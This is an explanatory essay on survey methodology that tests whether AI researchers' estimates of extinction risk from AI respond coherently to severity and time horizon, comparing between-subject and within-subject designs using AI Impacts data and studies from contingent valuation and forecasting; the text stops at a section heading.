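# Testing whether AI risk estimates respond to severity and time horizon: within-subject and between-subject survey designs

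## What severity and horizon questions ask, and what consistent answers look like

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent put a 5% chance on future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. The question set no time limit. Other respondents got the same question with "within the next 100 years" added, and their median answer was also 5%.

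AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has run four rounds of the survey since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues took part. The two groups' means differed slightly, at 16.2% without the time limit and 14.4% with it, so the limit may have had a small effect. In the next round, sent out in December 2024, the median without a time limit rose to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

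Anyone who uses such a number to set a budget or compare AI with other dangers needs to know what it is a probability of, which depends on the question's severity and horizon. Severity is how bad the outcome must be to count, and the horizon is the period within which it must happen. Some surveys specify both. MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked a panel of 272 experts in late 2025 about catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the survey defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The AI Impacts question without a time limit specifies a severity but no horizon.

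### Nested questions

A survey might ask for the chance that AI causes human extinction within 20 years and the chance that it does so within 100 years. Any future with extinction within 20 years also has extinction within 100, so the event in the second question contains the event in the first. Questions related in this way are called nested. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and AI causes extinction within 20 years in 30 of them and between years 20 and 100 in another 20. The answers should then be 3% and 5%.

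Monotonicity is the rule that a contained event may never get a higher probability than the event that contains it. It follows from simple addition:

P(within 100 years) = P(within 20 years) + P(after year 20 but within 100 years)

The last term cannot be negative, so a respondent who says 3% for 20 years can consistently say 3%, 5% or 60% for 100 years, but not 2%.

A flat answer is the same probability for both questions, say 5% and 5%. It obeys monotonicity, but it implies that the probability of extinction between year 20 and year 100 is exactly zero. A reversal is a higher probability for the contained event, say 8% within 20 years and 5% within 100. That would mean extinction by year 20 in 80 of the thousand futures and by year 100 in only 50, which is impossible under any belief about AI because the futures with extinction by year 100 include all those with extinction by year 20.

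Answers should also be consistent across levels of severity. Human extinction would mean more than a million deaths, so a respondent who gives extinction a 4% chance this century cannot consistently give more than a million deaths a 3% chance over the same period. When a survey varies both severity and time horizon, the answers form a grid. The figures here are invented.

| | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
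|---|---|---|
| More than a million deaths | 8% | 15% |
| Extinction | 2% | 5% |

In a coherent grid, probabilities never fall from left to right or rise from top to bottom. The 8% and the 5% could be swapped and the grid would still be coherent, because a million deaths within 20 years and extinction within 100 years can each happen without the other. The same issue arises when people compare figures from different surveys. IDM reports that the MIT panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe by 2030, and also mentions a forecasting tournament's figure of about 3% for extinction from AI this century. The panel's question has the lower severity and the tournament's has the longer horizon, so either figure could be higher without incoherence.

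Nesting also fails when one question includes an assumption that the other lacks. Grace and colleagues asked a question that assumes "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A respondent might give extinction a 10% chance on that assumption, give such machines a 50% chance of ever existing, and see no other way for AI to destroy humanity. Her answer to the question without the assumption should be 5%, which is consistent with her 10% answer.

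The event has to match as well. Permanent disempowerment could conceivably happen without a million deaths, so a respondent can consistently give 5% for "extinction or disempowerment" and 3% for "more than a million deaths".

### Incoherent, implausible, acceptable

Calling every odd pair of answers inconsistent conflates verdicts that should be kept separate.

Someone who estimates the risk at 8% over 20 years and 5% over 100 has given incoherent answers, whatever she believes about AI. Such reversals are the only answers that probability theory rules out.

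Giving the same probability for two time horizons is implausible when the respondent would agree, if asked, that the risk continues after the shorter one. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that AI destroys humanity within 100 years and a 5% chance that it ever does. An interviewer asks whether AI could still destroy humanity in year 150 if it had not done so by then, and she says it could. If she puts even a 2% chance on later extinction if humanity survives the century, her figure for "ever" should have been 5% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.9%. Her two original answers are consistent with each other, and her answers become incoherent only once she also states her belief about the later risk, which nobody had asked her about.

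Answering 5% for both time horizons can also be acceptable. Another respondent may think that the first machines to surpass people will either destroy humanity within a few years or prove controllable for good. He sees no added risk after those years, so he can accurately give the same estimate for both horizons.

The 2023 survey gives limited and mixed evidence on how many AI researchers could use this defence. The combined forecast in Grace and colleagues gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, about 75 years before a 100-year limit runs out. A researcher who shares that timeline and expects the danger to arrive with the machines has a decent reason to give the same number with and without the limit. But the 50% date for automating all occupations was 2116, which leaves nearly half the chance of full automation beyond the 100-year mark. If the danger comes with full automation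 and is equally likely whenever that happens, a 5% risk with no time limit would imply closer to 3% within 100 years. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts for the gap between the two dates, which persists in the newer round (2042 against 2098, as Portfolio reports). Both dates are aggregates, and the defence works only for a researcher whose own timeline supports it.

The matching defence on severity is that an AI able and willing to kill a million people would go on to kill everybody. Someone who believes this can give both events the same probability. This is a strong belief, since it rules out an AI-assisted epidemic or war that ends before killing everyone. The MIT panel does not seem to have thought about harm this way. According to IDM, when the experts rated severity from negligible to catastrophic, they spread their probability over the middle of the scale as well as the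 top. However, their top category began far short of extinction, so they may still have held an all-or-nothing view about harms within that category.

### Why a flat answer looks like worry

The worry that survey answers don't change when they should is older than surveys about AI. Environmental economists use contingent valuation, which asks people how much they would pay for something that has no market price, such as a cleaner lake. *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Carson, 1997) describes the critics' central charge that respondents do not respond to the characteristics of what they are valuing and, in particular, will not pay more for more of it. Economists call this insensitivity to scope. Carson wrote that practitioners readily concede that some surveys show it but dispute how general it is. The economist Jerry Hausman went further in 2012, and an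 OECD review of the method quotes his conclusion that respondents "invent their answers on the fly".

People who invent an answer may base it on how strongly they feel about the subject. If so, an answer of "5%" to a question about AI risk might mean something like "unlikely, but I take it seriously". That feeling doesn't depend on the time horizon, so people would give the same number for ten years as for a hundred.

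Estimates of AI risk can change greatly with how the question is asked, even when they should stay the same. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen example odds of unlikely events. If the same people's estimates also ignored the time horizon, it would be hard to keep calling them probabilities. The experiment did not involve AI researchers, though, and Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, defends her respondents' figures in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. She argues that a person whose real guess was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0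 or 1 and probably not 5. She adds that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. This is a fair reply to the charge that people who answer 5% really mean a much smaller number, but it does not show that they took the time horizon into account, because somebody can sincerely believe the risk is around 5% without ever having considered by when.

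Grace takes the agreement between versions of the question as a good sign. She writes that the versions let her check how robust the views are, and that anyone who gives 5% to the next century should give at least that to the whole of the future. This follows from monotonicity, and it supports the claim "at least 5%" as long as respondents are coherent. But robustness is desirable only when the change in wording shouldn't affect the answer, and a time limit changes the question. The medians can therefore reassure a reader who wants to know whether researchers see a serious risk, but they are a problem for one who wants to know how much of that risk falls in this century.

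Equal numbers alone cannot establish that an estimate came from worry, since a respondent who expects the danger early or not at all gives equal numbers too. Rounding can also produce them, because a person who believes 5% and 6% may well write 5% twice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) had audience members choose between ranges, so beliefs of 42% and 58% would both fall in the range from 40% to 60%. Vague wording is another possible cause. Grace concedes that it is unclear what respondents picture under "extremely bad outcomes", and a person who pictures the same outcome for both questions will give the same number.

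These explanations predict different answers when the horizon is cut to twelve months. Even a respondent who expects the danger early should lower his estimate to well below 5%, unless he thinks it is due this year. Someone who is reporting a level of worry has no reason to change his estimate.

Ordinary forecasts don't need such tests because they can be checked against outcomes. If it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, her forecasts are well calibrated, however she made them. The question with the 100-year limit stays open until 2123. The question without a limit can never resolve as "no", and if it resolves as "yes" there may be no one left to score it. The question about catastrophe by 2030 can be checked, at least for deaths and financial damage. For the other questions, most of the evidence anyone will get about the quality of the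 estimates is how they respond to changes in the question.

### Two ways to test

Researchers have two basic ways to vary the question. In a between-subject test, each respondent gets one version at random, and the researcher compares the groups' answers. For example, out of 1,000 people, 500 answer for 20 years and 500 for 100 years. Random assignment makes the two groups roughly alike in everything else, so if their mean answers are 6% and 12%, the horizon is the likely reason. In a within-subject test, each respondent answers several versions, and the researcher compares each person's answers. One respondent might say 4% for 20 years and 9% for 100 years, another 5% for both, and a third 8% and then 5%. Only this design can reveal a flat answer like the second or a reversal like the third, because detecting either requires two answers from the same person.

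Environmental economists use the same two designs, but call the between-subject test an external scope test and the within-subject test an internal scope test. *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach* places scope at the heart of the debate over whether contingent valuation is valid. Economic theory predicts a higher value for a larger good, so a flat result counts against the survey. For AI risk, probability theory requires only that the estimate not fall when the event is broadened.

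The comparison of 5% with 5% was between-subject. No respondent saw more than one version of the extinction question, so the medians don't show whether any single researcher would have given the same answer to different versions. In the same survey, half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone, such as high-level machine intelligence, would arrive by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but nobody got the extinction question in that form.

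## What comparing separate groups can and cannot show

Every between-subject test records each respondent's answer to only one version of a question. If a researcher gets the extinction question with the 100-year limit, the survey doesn't record what she would have answered without the limit. These missing answers limit what the test can prove.

### The answer nobody gave

Question A asks about a narrower event, such as extinction within 20 years, and question B asks about a wider event that contains it, such as extinction within 100 years. Each person in the sample has two possible answers: *a*, the one she would give if asked only A, and *b*, the one she would give if asked only B. She is coherent if *a* is no higher than *b*. Her answers are flat if the two are equal and reversed if *a* is higher. A between-subject test records only one of the two answers from each person.

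Random assignment partly makes up for having only one answer from each person. The people who answered A are a random sample of all respondents, so their answers show roughly how *a* varies across the whole sample, and the answers to B do the same for *b*. But the two sets of answers don't show which value of *a* goes with which value of *b*. A researcher may know that 40% of people would say 5% to A and that 40% would say 5% to B without knowing whether they are the same people.

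Coherence still has a visible consequence. Choose a threshold, say 10%. Any coherent person who says 10% or less to B also says 10% or less to A, because her *a* is no higher than her *b*. So at least as many people must be at or below 10% on A as on B. The same argument works for every threshold. Write F_A(t) for the share of A answers at or below t, and F_B(t) for the share of B answers at or below t. Then:

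If everyone is coherent, F_B(t) ≤ F_A(t) for every t.

If nobody would give a lower answer to B than to A, the mean, the median and every other percentile of the B answers should be at least as high as those of the A answers. If any of these is lower for B by more than chance can explain, at least one person would give a lower answer to B than to A.

But "at least as high" includes "equally high", so flat answers obey monotonicity. If everyone gave flat answers, the two distributions would be identical. Finding no difference between the groups therefore doesn't show that anyone's estimates are incoherent.

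Finding identical distributions of estimates for the 20-year and 100-year horizons is still informative. If some people would give a higher estimate for the longer horizon, others must give a lower one, because the two means are equal. So either everyone would give the same estimate for both horizons, or some people would reverse, giving a lower estimate for 100 years than for 20. This rules out the result a survey designer would hope for, in which nobody reverses and many people give a higher estimate for 100 years. Identical distributions therefore support the claim that respondents as a group ignored the horizon, but they don't show that any respondent broke the rules of probability.

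### How many people could be reversing

Drug trials have the same limitation. Each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so a trial that finds no average benefit can't show whether the drug did nothing or helped some patients and harmed as many others. *Sharp Bounds on the Distribution of Treatment Effects and Their Statistical Inference* (Yanqin Fan and Sang Soo Park, 2010) applies a 1981 result by G. D. Makarov to this problem. Its method uses the distributions of outcomes in the two groups to calculate the smallest and largest share of people who could have been harmed. The same reasoning gives the smallest and largest share of survey respondents who could be reversing.

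Start with the smallest share. Take the people who would say t or less to B, who are a share F_B(t) of everyone. Only a share F_A(t) of everyone would say t or less to A. If F_B(t) is the larger of the two, some people who say t or less to B must say more than t to A, and those people reverse. There are at least F_B(t) − F_A(t) of them. Since this holds at every threshold, the researcher can use the threshold that gives the highest figure:

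Smallest possible share of reversals = maximum over t of F_B(t) − F_A(t)

The result is never below zero, because both shares are 100% at the top of the scale.

For the largest share, count the people who cannot be reversing. A share F_A(t) would say t or less to A. Take away everyone who would say less than t to B. The people left say t or less to A and t or more to B, so they are coherent. They make up at least F_A(t) minus the share of B answers below t. Again the researcher picks the most informative threshold:

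Largest possible share of reversals = 1 − maximum over t of [F_A(t) − share of B answers below t]

In an invented example, 20% of people in each group answer 1%, 40% answer 5%, 20% answer 10% and 20% answer 50%. The distributions are identical, so F_B(t) − F_A(t) is zero everywhere and the smallest possible share of reversals is 0. A threshold of 5% gives the tightest upper limit on that share. In the A group, 60% answer 5% or less, and in the B group, 20% answer less than 5%. The difference is 40 percentage points, so at least 40% of people are coherent and at most 60% reverse. The other three answers, used as thresholds, each give a difference of only 20 points.

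The following pairing reaches the 60%.

| Share of people | Would say for 20 years (A) | Would say for 100 years (B) | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 1% | reversal |
| 20% | 10% | 5% | reversal |
| 20% | 50% | 5% | reversal |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | rise |
| 20% | 1% | 50% | rise |

In each column, one fifth of the answers are 1%, two fifths are 5%, one fifth are 10% and one fifth are 50%. The columns would have the same contents if each person gave the same answer to every question. A survey that asked each person only one of the questions would therefore collect the same data whether nobody was incoherent or three people in five were.

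When the two distributions are identical, the largest possible share of reversals is 100% minus the share of people who gave the most common answer. To reverse, people who gave that answer for 20 years must give a lower one for 100 years, and there may not be enough lower answers in the distribution for all of them. If no answer is common, nearly everyone could reverse. For example, if 100 people answered both questions and each whole percentage from 1% to 100% was given once per question, 99 of them could have answered one point higher for 20 years than for 100 years, while the last person answered 1% for 20 years and 100% for 100 years.

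The pairing in the table is implausible. It would be very odd for someone to answer 50% for 20 years and 5% for 100 years, and nearly as odd to answer 1% for 20 years and 50% for 100 years. A researcher could instead assume that people keep their rank, so that whoever is most worried about the 20-year question is also most worried about the 100-year one. Everyone in the example would then give the same estimate for both horizons. This assumption is probably close to the truth, but the survey didn't observe how individuals' answers pair up, so the researcher would be assuming most of what she wanted to find out.

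### Medians on a scale of round numbers

Reports of expert surveys often compare only medians. Equal medians are much weaker evidence than equal distributions that estimates don't respond to severity or time horizon, because people round their answers. When asked for a small probability, they tend to say 1%, 5% or 10%, and a median at one of these values stays there until enough answers move above or below it.

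In the AI Impacts survey, answers of 5% span a wide range of percentiles. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace considers the worst case for her headline result, in which the least worried respondents had left the survey or skipped the question. The true medians for her two kinds of extinction question would then be the 47.5th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, which are both still 5%.

Suppose 40% of a 20-year group answer 1%, 35% answer 5% and 25% answer 10%. In a 100-year group, 10% answer 1%, 45% answer 5% and 45% answer 20%. The median is 5% in both groups, but the mean is more than twice as high in the 100-year group (11.35%, compared with 4.65%). A reader who saw only the medians would conclude that respondents had ignored the horizon.

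Because answers heap on round numbers, a small change in opinion can also produce a large change in the median. Between the 2023 round and the next one, the median answer to the extinction question without a time limit doubled from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by about an eighth, from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents to the newer round, with all versions of the question pooled, gave 10% or more. If two or three in every hundred respondents had given slightly lower estimates, the pooled median would have fallen below 10%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, which suggests that respondents were choosing from a few round numbers.

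A comparison between groups should use the whole distribution, or at least the mean and the shares above several thresholds. A few people who answer 90% have a large effect on the mean, but it does change when people's answers shift.

### Three versions of the extinction question

AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The general version gives the cause of the catastrophe as "future AI advances" and has no time limit. Another version, first used in 2023, has a 100-year limit. The third, about loss of control, gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". About half the sample got the general version and about a quarter got each of the others. Grace and colleagues report the 2023 results.

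| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26.0% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2% |

The general event includes both the loss-of-control event and the 100-year event. Neither of those two includes the other, because loss of control could cause extinction 300 years from now, and something else could cause it in 30.

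The experiment is sound survey work. Only about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, so the figures may not hold for the whole field. The low response rate does not bias the comparison between versions, because the software divided people among them after they had agreed to take part. Skipping could have biased it if people who found one version silly had left it blank more often. But AI Impacts reports that at least 95% of respondents answered some version of each kind of extinction question, so any such difference could only have been small.

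An earlier question could have made answers to the different versions more similar. Everyone had already given a probability for "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" on the assumption that high-level machine intelligence exists. A respondent who had recently typed 5% may have typed 5% again at the end without thinking much about the new wording.

#### Does the 100-year limit matter?

The mean was 1.8 points lower with the limit than without it. Based on the group sizes and standard deviations in the table, the standard error of this difference is about 1.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 3.9 points. If the limit had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

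These data are as compatible with a difference of 3.5 points as with no difference, so the non-significant result does not show that the time limit had no effect. To claim that two versions drew the same answers, a researcher needs an equivalence test. She chooses beforehand the largest difference she would regard as negligible, then checks whether the data exclude a true difference larger than that in either direction. In the standard form, the 90% confidence interval has to fit inside this margin. Here the interval runs from just above 0 to about 3.6 points, so the two versions pass as equivalent with a margin of 4 points but not with a margin of 3.

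A four-point difference is large relative to a mean of 16.2%, since it would mean that the average respondent puts about a quarter of all the extinction risk from AI more than a century away. There is also a good case for a one-sided test, because the risk over all time cannot be lower than the risk within 100 years. That test gives a p-value almost exactly at the conventional 5% threshold. The spread of the answers also hints that some respondents noticed the 100-year limit. The interquartile range was 19 points in the general version and 19.9 points in the 100-year version. Given how people round, the most likely quartiles are 1% and 20% without the limit and 0.1% and 20% with it, so the least worried quarter may have given much smaller numbers when the limit was stated.

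The data do exclude a large effect. If the average respondent had applied the reasoning that turns a 5% risk with no time limit into about 3% within 100 years, the mean would have fallen by more than 6 points, well outside the interval. But many respondents would reject that reasoning because they expect the dangerous machines within decades. One commenter on *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away. Anyone who agrees should give nearly the same answer to either version. Similar answers could therefore reflect sound reasoning, which makes the comparison a weak test of whether researchers think about time at all.

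#### The contained event that scored higher

The loss-of-control version covers an event that is part of the general event, yet its median estimate was higher (10% against 5%), and so was its mean. The same happened in 2022, when the 162 respondents who answered the loss-of-control version had a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%, compared with 5% and 15.7% for the 149 who answered the general version.

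Grace found the 2022 result odd and suggested that chance could explain it. Different people answered the two versions, and the median respondent was close to the divide between those who say 5% and those who say 10%, so a small chance difference in who got which question could have doubled the median. That was a reasonable explanation at the time, since the 2022 means differed by 4.8 points with a standard error of about 2.7, a gap that chance could plausibly produce.

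The 2023 round was a much better test of whether chance explains the gap, because it had over four times as many respondents to the loss-of-control version and nearly nine times as many to the general one. The means differed by 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. Chance is a poor explanation even allowing for the three pairs of versions being compared. Grace was right about the medians, which exaggerate the gap because they jump between the values where answers cluster. But the mean, which doesn't have this problem, is still higher for the loss-of-control version, even though the general version includes that outcome.

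The bounds now give a lower limit above zero. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, depending on the version. The 51.4% must belong to loss of control, the only version with a median of 10%. The general version had a median of 5%, so its share was at least 41.2% and under 50%. The gap between the two shares is therefore 1 to 10 points. Taken at face value, at least that percentage of researchers would give loss of control 10% or more and the general event less than 10%, and the true number could be much higher. The means give another lower limit. One person's answer can be at most 100 points lower for the general event than for loss of control, so a drop of 3.2 points in the average requires reversals from at least 3.2% of people. If a typical reversal is 10 points, about a third of people must reverse.

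A question about the chance that "human inability to control" AI leads to extinction can be read as asking how likely extinction would be if humans could not control AI. Someone who reads it that way is giving a conditional probability, which AI Impacts didn't mean to ask for, and the questions are no longer nested, just as they aren't when one version assumes high-level machine intelligence. Naming a mechanism may also bring to mind a story that the vague phrase "future AI advances" does not, in which case some respondents broke a rule of probability by rating the narrower event as more likely than the broader one. The survey data can't show which explanation is right.

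The survey's 50% dates, 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the automation of all occupations, are a much larger reversal between groups. Grace and colleagues point out that if machines can do every task, it seems they can also do every occupation, or will be able to soon, so the second date should not be much later than the first. But AI Impacts told only the group forecasting high-level machine intelligence to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the occupations group first worked through individual jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people took automating occupations to include physical work or actual adoption. The gap of nearly 70 years is strong evidence that wording matters, but because the questions differed in so many ways, it is only weak evidence that anybody is incoherent.

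#### What follows about "at least 5%"

Grace uses both the loss-of-control version and the 100-year version of the question to infer that the general risk is at least 5%, since people who say at least 5% for a more specific cause should say at least 5% for the general event. Random assignment lets each group represent all respondents, so the argument is valid if respondents are coherent.

By the same argument, though, the median for the general event should have been at least 10%, because the general event includes the loss-of-control version, whose median was 10%. When AI Impacts put the general question directly to 1,321 people, their median was 5%. The inference fails in the one place where we can check it against the survey, because it assumes the answers are coherent and they aren't.

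The claim of "at least 5%" still holds because it rests directly on the general question, where the median answer was 5%. The other versions show that this number is robust to some changes of wording, but they can't justify a higher one.

The 2024 round might have settled whether asking about loss of control really draws higher answers, but the pooled average hides differences between the question versions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results, and Portfolio's summary gives a mean of 18.3% for the general version and 18.2% for all three versions pooled, from 1,489 answers. These means could be this close even if wording still mattered. In 2023, the loss-of-control and 100-year versions were 5 points apart, but one was above the general version and the other below it, so the pooled mean was 16.6%, close to the general mean of 16.2%.

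### Three months or six

The best-known test of whether forecasts respond to time horizon comes from a large forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues. In early 2012, when Syria's president Bashar al-Assad was facing a rebellion, they asked one randomly chosen group how likely his regime was to fall within three months, and another how likely it was to fall within six. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for work on insensitivity to scope, predicted that the time frame would make little difference. He expected people to weigh the arguments for and against the regime's fall, form a feeling about their balance, and report that feeling as a number whatever the deadline.

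*Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, reports that ordinary forecasters' estimates barely changed with the time horizon. They gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. The superforecasters, the small group with the best record in the tournament, gave 15% and 24%.

The ordinary forecasters gave the regime a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six. Together, these estimates imply that if the regime survived the first three months, its chance of falling in the next three would be 1/60, or under 2%. The forecasters would have to believe, implausibly, that a regime with its army defecting and fighting in its capital would become more than twenty times safer after three months. If its chance of falling had been the same in both quarters, the six-month figure would have been 64%. The superforecasters' estimates imply a 15% chance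 in the first quarter and, if the regime survived, about 11% in the second, which is plausible.

The Assad result is much better evidence of insensitivity than the 5% and 5% from AI researchers. The Assad question doubled a horizon over which nearly everyone expected the danger to continue, while AI Impacts added a time limit that many respondents think falls after the danger has passed. An ordinary forecaster could justify similar estimates for both Assad horizons by believing that the next three months would decide the war, but it is hard to believe that almost all of them thought so.

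Still, the experiment doesn't show that any particular person ignored the deadline. If the 40% and 41% are means and nobody would have given a lower estimate for the later deadline, the average increase would have been one point, and at most one person in ten could have raised their estimate by ten points or more. If more people than that would have raised it by ten points, others must have lowered theirs enough to offset them. The group data can't distinguish between a small response from most people and larger responses that cancel out.

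Mellers and her colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on other questions, and ordinary forecasters did respond to the time frame, though less than they should have. The Assad question is the most extreme case, so using it to show that people ignore deadlines overstates the average effect.

Tetlock and Gardner go beyond the data when they suggest that, since nobody saw both versions, superforecasters must have considered other time frames on their own before answering. This is a good guess about how people could give well-spaced answers without seeing the other question. But a nine-point difference between two group averages can't show how any one forecaster reasoned, because it could come from everyone adjusting a little or from a third of them adjusting a lot.

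### Each group brings its own yardstick

*How to Show That 9 > 221* (1999) reports an experiment in which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people on the internet to rate how large a number is on a ten-point scale. He randomly assigned one group to rate 9 and another to rate 221. The mean rating was 5.13 for 9 and 3.10 for 221. Birnbaum used the result to criticize between-subject designs, since a researcher who trusted this one would have to conclude that people think 9 is larger than 221.

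Separate groups rated 9 as larger than 221 on a ten-point scale, though no one who saw both numbers would say so. Birnbaum's explanation is that people who see only 9 compare it with other single digits, among which it is the largest, while people who see only 221 compare it with other three-digit numbers, among which it is small. The same rating therefore means different things in the two groups.

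In AI risk surveys, this problem is clearest with severity. A group asked about a catastrophe that kills a million people will probably think of wars and pandemics, several of which have done that in living memory. A group asked about extinction has only films and asteroids to think of. An answer of 5% may mean "unlikely, as these things go" to the first group and "alarmingly likely for something that has never happened" to the second. Because each question suggests its own standard of comparison, groups with very different beliefs can give the same number, which would hide a real sensitivity to severity. Different standards could also lead the extinction group to give the higher number, an ordering that no individual would endorse.

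One could object that this does not apply to probability estimates. A rating of "how large" has meaning only relative to what the rater has in mind, while 5% means one chance in twenty to everybody. The ends of the probability scale are fixed at impossible and certain. If respondents used the scale as intended, they would not each be applying their own standard.

The AI Impacts answers suggest that the format of a question affects the probability people give. An earlier question asked respondents to divide 100% among several possible long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. The mean for the general extinction question, which respondents answered later on its own, was 16.2%. The earlier figure should have been higher, because that question assumed that the machines would exist and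 its category was if anything broader. People apparently have a different sense of what a normal share is when they divide a fixed total among several outcomes than when they fill in a single empty box. The gap of about 7 points is four times the gap that the 100-year limit produced.

In the bounds, *a* and *b* are the answers a person would give to each question on its own. If Birnbaum had asked his respondents about 9 and 221 on separate days, some would very likely have rated 9 higher without believing that 9 is the larger number. Similarly, when the loss-of-control version scores higher than the general one, the bounds show that some researchers would give inconsistent answers to the questions in isolation, but not that any researcher would defend both answers after seeing them together.

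### When the groups pass and the people don't

Group comparisons can also make respondents look more sensitive to the time horizon than they are. Suppose 70% of respondents would say 5% for any horizon, and the other 30% would say 5% for 20 years and 25% for 100 years. The group means would be 5% and 11%. With a few hundred people in each group, the difference would be highly significant, and a report would probably say that respondents took account of the time horizon, even though 70% of them didn't.

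The result can pass even when some people reverse. In the worked example, a fifth of people answer 1% to A, two fifths answer 5%, a fifth answer 10% and a fifth answer 50%. If two fifths answered 5% to B and a fifth each answered 10%, 20% and 60%, the mean would rise from 14.2% to 20% and no percentile would fall. Yet the formula for the largest possible share of reversals gives 40%, because the people who say 10% and 50% to A could be the same people who say 5% to B.

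Thomas Heberlein and colleagues (2005), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, asked the same people to value a smaller and a larger amount of several environmental goods, including the wolves of northern Wisconsin. This let them run the scope test on both the whole sample and each respondent. They found that a sample could pass even when many of the people in it failed, because enough others gave much higher values for the larger amount to raise the average.

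Some of those individual failures were reasonable. A person can want some wolves in the forest but not a great many, so a lower value for more wolves may be an honest preference. Heberlein and colleagues concluded that failing a scope test is a poor reason on its own to throw out somebody's valuation. This defense doesn't apply to extinction estimates, because the chance of extinction within 100 years cannot be smaller than the chance within 20. A respondent who gives a lower chance for 100 years than for 20 has made a mistake, even if her group as a whole passes the test.

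## Asking one person several nested questions

Heberlein and colleagues could tell which people failed the scope test because each person had valued both amounts. A survey about AI can likewise ask every respondent for the chance of extinction within 20 years and within 100 years. Researchers can then identify anyone who gives a higher chance for the shorter period.

### What a second answer adds

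In the invented sample with identical distributions, the data from separate groups were consistent with any share of reversals from zero to 60%. If the same people answer both questions, the researcher can count the reversals. She can also see how many people gave the same answer to both and how much the rest raised theirs.

Asking each person both questions also requires fewer respondents than asking separate groups. AI Impacts compared its general version with its 100-year version using about 2,000 people, and the standard error of the difference was 1.1 percentage points. Most of that error came from differences between researchers that had nothing to do with the time limit. If 655 people had answered both versions, and their two answers had correlated at 0.9, the standard error would have been about 0.4 points, which is small enough to tell whether a gap of 1.8 points was real.

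Asking one person both questions also deals with Birnbaum's problem that respondents may judge different questions by different standards. A respondent who sees both "a million deaths" and "extinction" can compare them directly, whatever films or pandemics each phrase brings to mind.

Someone who gives a lower probability for a longer period may still have coherent beliefs. After answering 5% for "within 20 years", she may take "within 100 years" to mean the years from 20 to 100 and answer 3%, which makes her estimate for the full 100 years 8%. Asking the questions together encourages this reading, because in ordinary conversation people don't ask again about a period they have already covered. Researchers have to rule it out before they call a respondent incoherent.

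### What the second question gives away

Suppose a respondent would estimate the risk at 5% whether she was asked only about 20 years or only about 100 years. When asked both questions, she types 5% for 20 years, sees the same question with a different number of years, realises that the years must matter, and types 8% for 100 years. She passes the test, but only because the second question drew her attention to the time limit.

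Another respondent would have answered 2% and 10% if asked each question separately. Asked both, he answers 2% to the first, then adjusts up from that number and answers 4% to the second. This effect, called anchoring, makes him look less sensitive to the time horizon than he is. A third respondent may have no view about the later years and raise her second answer a little because she thinks a sensible person would.

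These distortions run in different directions, so a researcher can't correct for them by adding or subtracting a standard amount. A pass shows that a person can take the time horizon into account when the survey gives her two to compare, but she might still have given the same answer to a single question with a different time limit. This is a serious limitation for AI risk, because headline figures such as the 5% from AI Impacts are answers to a single question.

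In *Less Is Better* (1998), Christopher Hsee showed how much seeing a second item can change people's valuations. One tableware set had 24 intact pieces. A larger set had the same 24 pieces plus 16 cups and saucers, nine of them broken, so it had seven more intact pieces than the smaller set. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller and about $23 for the larger. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger, about $32 against $30.

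Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge alone. People know that broken cups are bad, but few know whether 24 pieces is a lot. "Within 100 years" may likewise mean little to people until they see it next to "within 20 years". Lambdin and Shaffer (2009), in *Are within-subjects designs transparent?*, cite research on joint and separate evaluation as showing predictable cases where the two designs lead to different conclusions.

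### One problem, three kinds of test

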